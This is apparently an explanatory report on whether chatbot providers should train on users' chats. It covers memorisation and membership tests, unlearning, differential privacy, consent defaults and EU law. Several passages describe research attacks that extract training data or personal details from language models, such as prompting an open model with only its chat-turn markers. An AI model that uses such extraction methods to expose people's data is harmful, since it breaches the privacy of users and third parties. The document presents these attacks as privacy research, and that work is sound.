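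Suppose someone tests 100,000 texts, 200 of which were in the training data. With a detection rate of 3.8%, the test finds about eight of the 200 and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other texts.

Repetition changes the result. The table shows the share of scientific papers that the test caught, again with 1% false alarms.

| Times the paper appeared in training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
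| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs, so the higher figures are rough. The type of text also matters. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for short posts from question-and-answer sites, the test caught 52% of those that had appeared once. The shop owner's request is much more like those posts than like a scientific paper. But this result required a nearly identical model that had not seen the posts, and no outsider has one for ChatGPT. When the researchers used an earlier published version of OLMo for comparison instead, the average share caught across all types of document fell from 16.5% to 2.8%.

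The traces faded as training continued. Documents from the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run. Post-training then removed little of what was left, and 89% of the average effect remained.

### How much post-training data a model memorises

Those documents were used in pretraining, whereas user chats more plausibly enter during post-training, where memorisation depends heavily on the training method. The main early evidence comes from *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), in which Google researchers trained small models on artificial Python programs, some containing file paths with invented people's names.

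| How the developers used the programs | Ordinary code memorised | File paths with names memorised |
|---|---|---|
| As answers to imitate | 17.6% | 50% |
| To train a reward model, which then scored the main model | 0.9% | 0% |
| As preference data, without a reward model | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The last row shows results for a close relative of DPO on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger one memorised slightly more. A reward model passes on only a score for each answer, so very little of the original text can reach the chatbot. Under 0.5% of the prompts used for reinforcement learning were memorised after 70 passes through the data. So the chatbot is much less likely to be able to repeat the shop owner's chat if the chat is used to train a reward model than if the chatbot learns to imitate it. The big providers don't disclose which method they use.

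*From Representation to Readout* (2026) found a similar contrast with maths problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's loss was 0.16 lower on problems it had trained on than on similar ones it hadn't. After reinforcement learning with an automatic check, the gap was under 0.01.

Later training doesn't reliably erase what a model learned in fine-tuning. Pappu and colleagues found that a model that had memorised 319 programs retained between 43% and 47% of them after reinforcement learning.

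*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can reproduce post-training data without being prompted with any of the original text. Chat models learn during post-training that a special marker opens the user's turn. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers, and it wrote both a user's question and an answer. They collected a million outputs this way and compared them with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning.

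Many of the model's outputs matched its training data closely in meaning but not word for word. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the right numbers and solution but changed some of the incorrect multiple-choice options. The original and the reproduction scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but only 0.70 for similarity of spelling, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by spelling misses at least 90% of the training data that people can extract.

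That measure makes sense for a company worried about a rival copying its training data, but it overstates the privacy risk. A letter that matches the shop owner's except for the customer's name and phone number would count as extracted, even though it would reveal nobody's details.

Barbero and colleagues also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, repeated some of its training questions verbatim. During that training, the probability of the model producing some questions rose about a million times, from around 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This seems at odds with the low rates in the other two studies, and the researchers say they do not know the mechanism. The method works on open models, where anyone can enter the special markers, but companies such as OpenAI control those markers themselves.

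### When a model memorises a private detail

Whether a model memorises a phone number depends on more than repetition. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. They later hid each code and checked where the model ranked it among all 10,000 possible codes.

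When the customer's message contained the code during training, the code's typical rank was worse than 4,000th even after 64 repetitions, because the model had learned to copy the code from the message instead of memorizing it. When the message left the code out, the typical rank was first after 16 repetitions, because the model could produce the code only by associating it with that customer.

This is reassuring for the shop owner, since a chatbot that drafts a letter usually copies the phone number from the owner's message. But it suggests a risk in de-identification that the study didn't test. If a filter masks the number in the message but misses it in the letter, the model can no longer copy it when training on that example and has to remember it instead.

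Other people's data also matters. In a related experiment with screenshots, Schwarzschild and colleagues hid longer codes from the input and ranked each one among 20,000 candidates. Random guessing would typically rank the correct code around 10,000th.

| Times the code appeared in training | Typical rank | Typical rank when other codes appeared 8 or 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,160 | 160 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 |

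Even a code that appeared only once in the training data left a trace in the model, and the trace was stronger when the model had been trained to memorise other codes. But the training set had only 10,000 examples, so each one affected the model far more than a single chat would in a large provider's data.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested a more realistic attack. Furukawa and Oprea added invented personal details to medical conversations, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on those conversations, and then tried to recover the details from a person's name alone.

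| Detail | In the top 5 guesses | In the top 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| City | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Some of the correct guesses were probably luck, since a name often suggests an e-mail address and some cities are common. Dates of birth, which are hard to guess, were almost impossible to recover. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could see the probability of each token. The dataset was small, the model was trained on it five times, the details appeared in the chatbot's answers, and some people had several conversations.

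### The risk to one ordinary user

If an ordinary chat appears only once in a large provider's training data, a stranger is very unlikely to be able to extract anything private in it from the model. No published test has measured this risk for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but the results for text that appears once support this conclusion. The sales query carries even less risk. A model might reproduce it word for word, but only because thousands of tutorials contain nearly the same query, and it would reveal nothing about the owner.

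The customer list is a greater concern. If the owner pastes it into 40 chats to write 40 letters, the same names and numbers could appear 40 times in the training data. Software that removes duplicate chats might keep all 40, because the letters differ. A provider can also repeat the text by training on the same data several times. People who want to keep private text out of a model have more reason to worry about a distinctive text they paste in every week than about one careless message.

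Andreas Thom was worried about ideas rather than wording, and the OLMo experiment shows how hard it would be to prove that a model had learned an idea from one person's chats. After training, the model assigned higher probability even to scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had kept out of its training data, because it had trained on similar papers. This effect was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on the paper itself. A model's familiarity with a method is therefore weak evidence that it trained on one person's chats about it, though it doesn't rule that out.

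### Training again without the data

The only certain way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model from a point before it was trained on the chat. Doing this for each request would cost far too much for a large model. Atlassian's promise to retrain after a business customer opts out is unusual. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it, though none was a large chatbot developer.

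Providers replace their models often, so a chat that a user deletes in time can stay out of the next one. The chat may still influence the new model if the provider trains it on text written by the old one, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Barbero and colleagues trained a fresh model on about 930,000 examples extracted from an older one, and it performed nearly as well as the original on most tests. It mostly picked up general skill, and a specific detail such as a single customer's phone number would be much less likely to carry over.

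### Approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data without starting again. A simple version trains the finished model a little further to reduce

L(keep) − λ · L(forget)

where L(keep) is the model's prediction loss on text it should still handle well, L(forget) is its loss on the text to remove, and λ sets how strongly to push that text out. Training makes the unwanted text less likely while trying to leave everything else alone.

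Unlearning often appears to work until someone compresses the model. To make a model cheaper to run, developers commonly round each parameter to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits instead of the usual 16. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), even strong unlearning may change each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model by only about 0.000001, while the rounding levels are about 0.00084 apart. Nearly every parameter then rounds to the same value as before, and the compressed model behaves as if it had never gone through unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back in some settings.

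*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

Some newer unlearning methods withstand rounding better, so the problem may be solvable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, a score for verbatim recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after 4-bit rounding on a collection of news articles and stayed at 0.9 on a collection of books. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery of the removed material, though its method loses some general quality.

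Unlearning one person's chat would also be hard to verify. An auditor would have to show that the trace was gone, but the best test in the OLMo experiment usually couldn't detect text that had appeared only once in the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training, so there is less to remove afterwards. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

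P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If ε is 0, the record can change the probability of any outcome by at most δ.

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance when a given record is left out of training has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance when the record is included. The guarantee also limits how well anyone can test whether a record was in the training data. A test with a 1% false alarm rate could identify at most about 7.4% of the records that were.

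Private training changes each update as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of records, in VaultGemma's case about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.
2. It calculates separately how each record would change the parameters. This list of changes is the record's gradient, g_i.
3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that no record can push the model too hard.
4. It adds the gradients together, then adds random noise to the total.
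5. It divides by the batch size B, updates the parameters and keeps count of the privacy used so far.

The gradient that updates the model is then

g = (1/B) · (Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise)

where ‖g_i‖ is the gradient's length. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σC for each parameter, and σ was about 0.61 for VaultGemma. One sequence can add at most C to the total, so the noise largely hides it. A pattern that thousands of sequences share adds up to much more and still gets through. The model can therefore learn how to write a sales query without learning whose shop it was for.

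Google tested about a million passages from the training data and detected no memorisation. Quality was much lower, as the scores below show. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without the protection | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
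| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller but consistent gap in the accuracy of longer answers. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and Gemma 3 scored 51.9%. On science, they scored 39.5% and 50.4%. Both comparisons probably overstate somewhat how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the older training recipe of Gemma 2.

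VaultGemma's guarantee also covers each sequence rather than each person. If the same customer list appears in eight sequences, the effective ε rises to 16 and e^ε to almost nine million, too large a factor to offer meaningful protection. To guarantee protection for each user, a provider would have to limit the combined effect of everything that person wrote, which would require more noise or more data.

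A provider could apply differential privacy only to the training stage that uses chats, which would be cheaper than pretraining a model with it. Google warns that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, but that matters less if the aim is to protect chats added after pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe steps to reduce personal details in their training data, but neither mentions a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from one user.

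## How the default decides who takes part

Providers can rarely remove a chat's influence from a finished model, so the most important decision is whether to train on the chat in the first place. If users never open the settings menu, the provider makes that decision for them by choosing the default. The shop owner left ChatGPT's training setting alone for six months, and the chats from that period became eligible for training without the owner ever agreeing or refusing.

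### How often people keep a default

In the best-known experiment on privacy defaults, reported in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 277 members of an online panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be notified, 48.2% agreed, compared with 96.3% when they had to tick a box to avoid being notified.

The two boxes differed in wording as well as in their default, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 235 people to separate the two effects. Everyone saw a "Yes" and a "No" button. The table shows how many agreed to hear about more surveys.

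| Statement | Refusal pre-selected | Nothing pre-selected | Agreement pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

Changing the default changed the share of people who agreed by about 30 percentage points with either wording. When nothing was pre-selected, people agreed about as often as when agreement was pre-selected. But the participants had already joined a survey panel, so they were probably more willing to take surveys than most people are to share their chats.

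Each version of the question had only about 39 respondents. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans and found no overall default effect. Agreement was 60.5% when agreeing was the default and 61.1% when refusing was. The wording mattered far more. 91.7% agreed when the question was worded positively and 28.9% when it was worded negatively, perhaps partly because some people misread the "NOT".

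The same team did reproduce a default effect for organ donation, but a smaller one. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that in the original study, 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 79% when nothing was pre-selected and 42% when they had to opt in. In the repeat, the figures were 73.5%, 69.7% and 62.5%.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely, with 46 results showing a clear increase, ten no clear effect and two a decrease. It tended to be larger for consumer choices. The average comes from choices about organ donation, pensions and shopping, so it can't be used to predict how many people would keep a chatbot's default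 training setting.

### Apple reverses a default

The largest test of an opt-in default involved advertising. Until April 2021, apps on Apple devices could track a user across other companies' apps unless the user had switched tracking off. Apple then required each app to ask permission through a standard prompt with buttons to allow or refuse tracking. An app that never asked could not use Apple's advertising identifier to track anyone.

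*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the result in 19 countries, using data on about 30 billion advertising slots a day. In the United States, the trackable share fell from 73% to 18%. The table compares the share on the first and last days of the study. Each percentage is a share of the people remaining after the previous row, weighted by the number of advertising slots they generated.

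| Step | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (apps may not track children) | 93% | 93% |
| Had not opted out for the whole device | 79% | 54% |
| Received the app's request | Not required | 93% |
| Agreed | Not required | 36% |
| Trackable in the end | 74% | 17% |

The share on Android phones, where the rules had not changed, stayed at about 94%. Across the 19 countries, the share on Apple devices fell by an average of 46 percentage points, and the smallest fall was 24 points, in Indonesia. The researchers estimate that American publishers' advertising revenue from Apple users fell by about a fifth, which helps explain why companies care about defaults.

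Early reports gave an even lower figure. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* cites data from the analytics company Flurry. The figure was lower mainly because of how Flurry counted refusals. According to Balasubramanian's *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate*, Flurry counted a person who had blocked all requests as refusing in every app, including apps that had never made one.

Apple reversed the default and, at the same time, asked people a plain question. The question was about being tracked across other companies' apps and websites, which probably sounds worse than helping to improve a chatbot. The refusal rate therefore can't be applied to chatbots, but it does show that many of the people who take part under an opt-out can be reluctant to do so.

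### Why people leave settings alone

Changing a setting takes at least a little effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that effort explained the differences between the studies' results, but few of those studies varied it much. Effort varies a great deal in real systems. Chileans could once decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

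People also read a default as advice. Defaults worked better in studies where they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, and other research has found that they work less well when people distrust whoever set them. ChatGPT's label for its training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", makes leaving it on sound considerate.

Many people don't notice they have a choice. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 69% of American internet users did not know how they had ended up on e-mail lists. Apple's prompts seem to have made people notice their choice. The share who opted out for the whole device rose from 21% to 46%, although a similar setting had existed before.

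An opt-out that people have to look for can go almost unused. Kormylo and Adjerid's *Reconsidering Privacy Choices* cites a finding that Americans used the advertising industry's AdChoices opt-out in only 0.23% of ad impressions.

### What is known about chatbot users

In the notices and help pages that explain their training settings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not report what share of users opt out. The companies must know this figure, since their systems have to apply each user's choice. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether chatbot users behave more like the people who ignored AdChoices or the people who refused Apple's prompt.

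Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. As Christakis reports them, these figures don't measure whether people know that their chats may be used for training, or where to opt out.

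### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic was the last of the large providers to start training on consumer chats by default. In June 2024 it said that it did not train its generative models on users' data "unless a user gives us explicit permission to do so", and that it had never yet trained them on such data (quoted in Willison, 2024). Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described the same default that December. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* from this period already allowed training on chats that its systems had flagged or users had reported, but otherwise required an explicit opt-in.

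On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. The change covered new chats and old ones that the user resumed. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users would see a pop-up. Anthropic first set a deadline of 28 September, then moved it to 8 October. After that date, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

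In *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025), The Verge described the pop-up as having a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. Below the button, in smaller print, a switch for training was already on. A "Not now" button let users put off the decision until the deadline.

The switch also determined whether Anthropic kept chats for the usual 30 days or for five years. Anthropic would keep users' feedback on Claude's answers for five years too.

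Anthropic said the data would help it detect harmful content, flag fewer harmless conversations, and improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. According to heise's *Opt-out required* (2025), it justified the longer storage by saying that models released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over long periods makes models more predictable. This is a good reason to keep data for more than 30 days. But five years is two and a half times the longer development period, so the argument works only if the company reuses the same chats for several generations of models.

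Critics questioned Anthropic's motive and the design of its pop-up. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, argued that Anthropic needed conversations to compete with OpenAI and Google, and that the layout made people likely to agree without noticing. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) called the pop-up a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice, citing the small switch, the faint "Not now" button and the friendly wording about helping. It considered the design unlawful in Europe. It also noted that OpenAI had trained on chats by default from the start. Anthropic at least showed existing users a notice before the change applied to them.

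Whether this was a forced choice or an opt-out depends on what the user did with the pop-up.

| What an existing user did | Result |
|---|---|
| Clicked "Not now" | No training under the new terms, but the user had to choose by the deadline to keep using Claude |
| Clicked "Accept" and left the switch alone | Anthropic could train on new and resumed chats |
| Turned the switch off, then clicked "Accept" | Anthropic could not train on them, apart from exceptions such as flagged chats |

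Anthropic required users to respond but had preselected the answer that allowed training. Someone who never responded would have lost access, so The Decoder's claim that anyone who had not opted out by the deadline would be allowing training is too simple. Anthropic's description of the change as giving users a choice is also incomplete, because it leaves out the default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, compared versions of the privacy policy and found that it had moved from opt-in to opt-out. The later wording, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* reproduces, allows training "unless you opt out through your account settings".

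### Who contributes under each default

Kormylo and Adjerid's experiment was closer to the chatbot case because it involved sensitive disclosures. Participants completed three questionnaires on subjects such as sexual behaviour and criminal history. Each time, they could stay anonymous or log in, which linked their answers to a profile with their demographic details. About 92% logged in when logging in was pre-selected, 81% when neither option was pre-selected, and 51% when staying anonymous was pre-selected.

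If chatbot users behaved this way, participation would fall by only about 11 percentage points when a provider replaced a switch that is on by default with a question that has no preselected answer. Apple's experience suggests the drop could be much larger.

The default also affects which people take part. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 3,000 of them programmers. If the provider asked everyone directly, 70% of the programmers and 50% of the others would agree to training. Without being asked, 40% of the programmers would find the setting and choose what they want, but only 10% of the others would. Let m be the share of a group who would agree if asked, and a the share who act without being asked. The share who contribute is then:

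Opt-out: 1 − a(1 − m)

Opt-in: a · m

Required choice: m

| Rule | Programmers who contribute | Others who contribute | Total | Programmers' share | Contributors who would have refused if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 2,640 | 6,650 | 9,290 | 28% | 3,690 |
| Opt-in | 840 | 350 | 1,190 | 71% | 0 |
| Required choice | 2,100 | 3,500 | 5,600 | 38% | 0 |

The opt-out produces the most data, and its mix is closest to the real one, in which 30% of users are programmers. But two in five contributors would have said no. The opt-in includes nobody who would have refused, but it misses 4,410 people who would have agreed, and most of its data comes from programmers. That data would include few vague training examples like the shop owner's request, since a programmer is more likely to specify the period. The required choice comes much closer to the real mix than the opt-in does, and it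 still includes only people who agreed.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out people who treat the default as a recommendation or click the first button they see. If everyone had to choose, some of those 5,600 people would not have read the question.

### The arguments for and against training by default

The best argument for an opt-out is that it produces a more representative mix of data. Volunteers differ from other users, just as people who rate answers differ from those who don't, and a model trained mainly on volunteers' chats may serve everyone else less well. A provider that knew how volunteers differed from other users could, however, correct the mix by weighting the chats, as with ratings. The argument that an opt-out produces more data is weaker, because at the example's opt-in rate of about 12%, a service with 500 million users would still have about 60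 million contributors.

Supporters can also appeal to fairness. Better models benefit everyone who uses them, including people who opt out, so each person has a reason to let others contribute. A model is also very unlikely to reveal anything private from one ordinary chat.

Some chats carry much more risk than others, and under an opt-out system the company collects them unless the user acts. Someone who describes an illness to a chatbot may have more reason than most to refuse, yet not know that a contractor might read the conversation. Users can also expose people who had no say, as when a shop owner who knowingly allows training pastes in a customer list.

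Providers already exclude most business customers' conversations from training by default, and Anthropic's change didn't apply to business accounts. A shop owner who keeps confidential information in a personal account needs the same protection, but has to find the setting and opt out to get it.

King, who led the comparison of six American developers, wants training to require an affirmative opt-in. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* quotes King as saying that society needs to weigh whether the gains in capability are worth "the considerable loss of consumer privacy". That is hard to judge while providers don't disclose how much real chats improve their models or how many people opt out. The need for a good mix of data justifies asking everyone, but not counting people who were never asked as having agreed, since a required choice could supply much of the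 same variety.

### What consent requires

Someone who has never heard of a training setting has not agreed to anything by leaving it on. Silence can be agreement when people have heard the question and could easily have answered, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections to a proposal and nobody speaks.

Consent therefore requires that people know what they are agreeing to and have a real alternative. Common designs differ on both points.

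| Design | Does the user know? | What does refusing cost? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: a switch in the menu, already on | Only if they have looked or read about it | Little beyond finding the switch |
| Gemini: one switch for storage and training, already on | Only if they have looked or read about it | Saved chats, which makes long tasks hard to resume |
| Claude in 2025: a pop-up with the switch already on | They saw a notice but may have missed the switch | Little, for those who noticed |
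| Two equal buttons, nothing pre-set | They have at least seen the question | Nothing, if the service stays the same |
| A switch that starts off | Those who take part turned it on themselves | Nothing |

Asking people repeatedly would not remove the effect of a default. In Kormylo and Adjerid's experiment, that effect grew with repetition. When logging in was pre-selected, the share of people who logged in rose by about two percentage points each time they saw the choice, and when anonymity was pre-selected, it fell by about four.

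Consent should also be for a specific purpose, and changing the default would not make it so. "Improve Claude" and "Improve the model for everyone" can cover using conversations as text for the model to imitate, as test questions and as material for human reviewers. The shop owner might be happy for a provider to test new models on the sales query but not want a model to learn to reproduce the customer letter, and a single switch doesn't allow that choice.

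The last requirement is the power to withdraw. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a user turns training off, the company stops using that person's stored or new chats in future training runs. The company made the same promise in an e-mail to users about the 2025 change, quoted by MediaPost. This is better than OpenAI's promise, which clearly covers only new conversations. But it does not cover training that has already started, and no opt-out changes a finished model, so asking users clearly beforehand is more important.

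### Other ways to ask

The simplest improvement would be to keep Anthropic's compulsory pop-up but replace the pre-set switch with two buttons of equal size, one to allow training and one to refuse. Providers that want to keep a default could at least explain beside the switch that it starts on because they want more training data. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of research, lists disclosing the intent behind a default among the design features that affect whether it is legitimate.

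Christakis recommends separating choices that providers now combine. Users should be able to keep their full chat history without allowing training, and to refuse training without a later thumbs up overriding that refusal. A provider could also ask about one chat at a time. After the corrected sales query, the chatbot could ask to use that conversation, and the owner would know exactly what was in it. People would tire of frequent requests, and those who agreed would again be volunteers.

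For the most sensitive subjects, starting with health, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode", a separate area of the app. The provider would not use chats in this mode for advertising, and would train on them only under narrow safety exceptions. It would delete them quickly and let staff read them only in exceptional, recorded cases. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a user's medical history from one conversation to the next, in a profile stored apart from the rest of the service. Someone would still have to notice that a conversation belonged in Sealed Mode, and a person who starts by asking for dinner ideas may not mention diabetes until the tenth message.

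## What the law accepts as permission

Whether a provider has to ask before training on someone's chats depends largely on where that person lives. In the European Union, the provider needs a legal ground, and consent is only one option. American regulators mostly look at whether a company kept its promises. Chinese law requires consent by default, but official guidance allows providers of ordinary chatbots to offer an opt-out setting instead.

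### Two legal grounds in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to all information about identifiable people. It covers the shop owner's chat as long as OpenAI can link it to an account, and afterwards if someone could still reasonably work out who wrote it. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such information, and the two that matter for training are consent and legitimate interests.

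Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear action. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to Planet49, a German lottery site that had pre-ticked a box allowing advertising cookies. The court noted that a user who leaves such a box ticked may never have read the text beside it. A training switch that is on by default has the same problem, so leaving it on cannot count as consent.

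A company that relies on legitimate interests does not need people's agreement to use their personal data. It can use the data for a purpose of its own if the data is necessary for that purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. OpenAI relies on this ground for training. Chiara (2025), a legal scholar's report on the Italian case against the company, describes the opt-out OpenAI gave users and its written assessment of whether the processing was necessary. In Europe, then, the switch in ChatGPT's settings is a safeguard that helps OpenAI argue that it did not need permission, rather than a record of anyone's permission.

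### The three-step test applied to chats

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained in December 2024 how this ground applies to AI models. Its Opinion 28/2024 does not bind courts, but regulators can be expected to follow it. A company has to pass three steps:

1. **Interest.** The purpose must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The opinion accepts that developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
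2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose equally well.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the company's interest.

A chatbot provider should pass the first step easily, provided it says something more precise than that it wants to improve its services.

Necessity is harder to show. The provider has to explain why volunteers' chats, paid writers or artificial conversations would not be enough. It could point out that volunteers differ from other users and that AI graders miss faults users notice. But it also has to justify how much data it uses. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT on 33,000 prompts, and a provider that could get the same benefit from a small sample would struggle to defend using everyone's chats. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the provider, though the provider can give its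 reasons to the regulator without publishing them.

The balance depends heavily on what users expect. According to the opinion, mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect it. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that people generally do not expect their data to train models, which counts against the company. Safeguards can help offset this. The opinion's examples include masking identifiers, waiting between collection and training so that people can object, and offering an opt-out that requires no reason.

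The same company could pass the test for one chat and fail it for another.

| Chat | What helps the provider | What counts against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected sales query | It reveals almost nothing, and the owner can opt out | The owner may not know about the training | Probably lawful |
| A letter with customers' names and phone numbers | A filter removes most of them | The customers saw no notice and have no switch | Doubtful |
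| A question about the user's diabetes | The user can opt out | The GDPR has a stricter rule for health data | Unlawful unless an exception applies |

These are applications of the test, not decisions by a regulator. Christakis (2026) notes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that regulators and scholars have paid much less attention to private chats than to data that developers collect from the web.

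A German ruling gives some idea of how a court might reason about training on chats. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal ground for the training, partly because users could object or make their posts private. A chatbot provider would find this argument harder to make, because users never published their chats.

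### The right to object

Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. ChatGPT's opt-out switch is less restrictive, because users don't have to give a reason and OpenAI does not weigh the request.

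The exception for rated chats is harder to reconcile with this right. Someone who has objected to training and then rates one answer has hardly agreed to training on a customer list from earlier in the chat, unless a notice beside the button makes clear that the rating covers the whole conversation. A provider could still argue that clicking thumbs up or down gives fresh permission.

An objection also comes too late once a model has been trained, which is why ztfr.eu calls the right largely theoretical at that point. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the model. But the opinion treats a model as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. The low extraction rates for text that appears only once would support a provider's claim that its model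 is anonymous, though the results for repeated text would weaken it.

### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other subjects, with some exceptions. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests.

This is a serious problem for anyone training on chats, because people mention such things without warning. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A provider can try to filter out health details before training, but by then it has already collected them. It may be able to justify storing them to answer the user's question, since the user asked for that, but training is a different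 purpose and needs its own justification.

Christakis cites the EDPB's view that warning users not to type anything sensitive is an incomplete response on its own and risks shifting responsibility onto them, especially when the product keeps encouraging them to confide. A user's explicit consent also would not cover other people they mention. For example, a parent who describes a neighbour's illness cannot consent on the neighbour's behalf.

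### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, brought the best-known European case about ChatGPT's training. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban after OpenAI agreed to changes. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that these included a new form that let people in the EU refuse to let OpenAI train on their data. The first European opt-out was thus a condition for resuming service in Italy. OpenAI introduced its general setting for turning off training at about the same time.

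The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports. The Tribunale di Roma's judgment on OpenAI's appeal (2026) describes the charge more narrowly, as a failure to prove that the company had identified a legal ground before it started training. The Garante had earlier told OpenAI that it could use either consent or legitimate interests, so the fine did not mean that training on users' data always requires consent.

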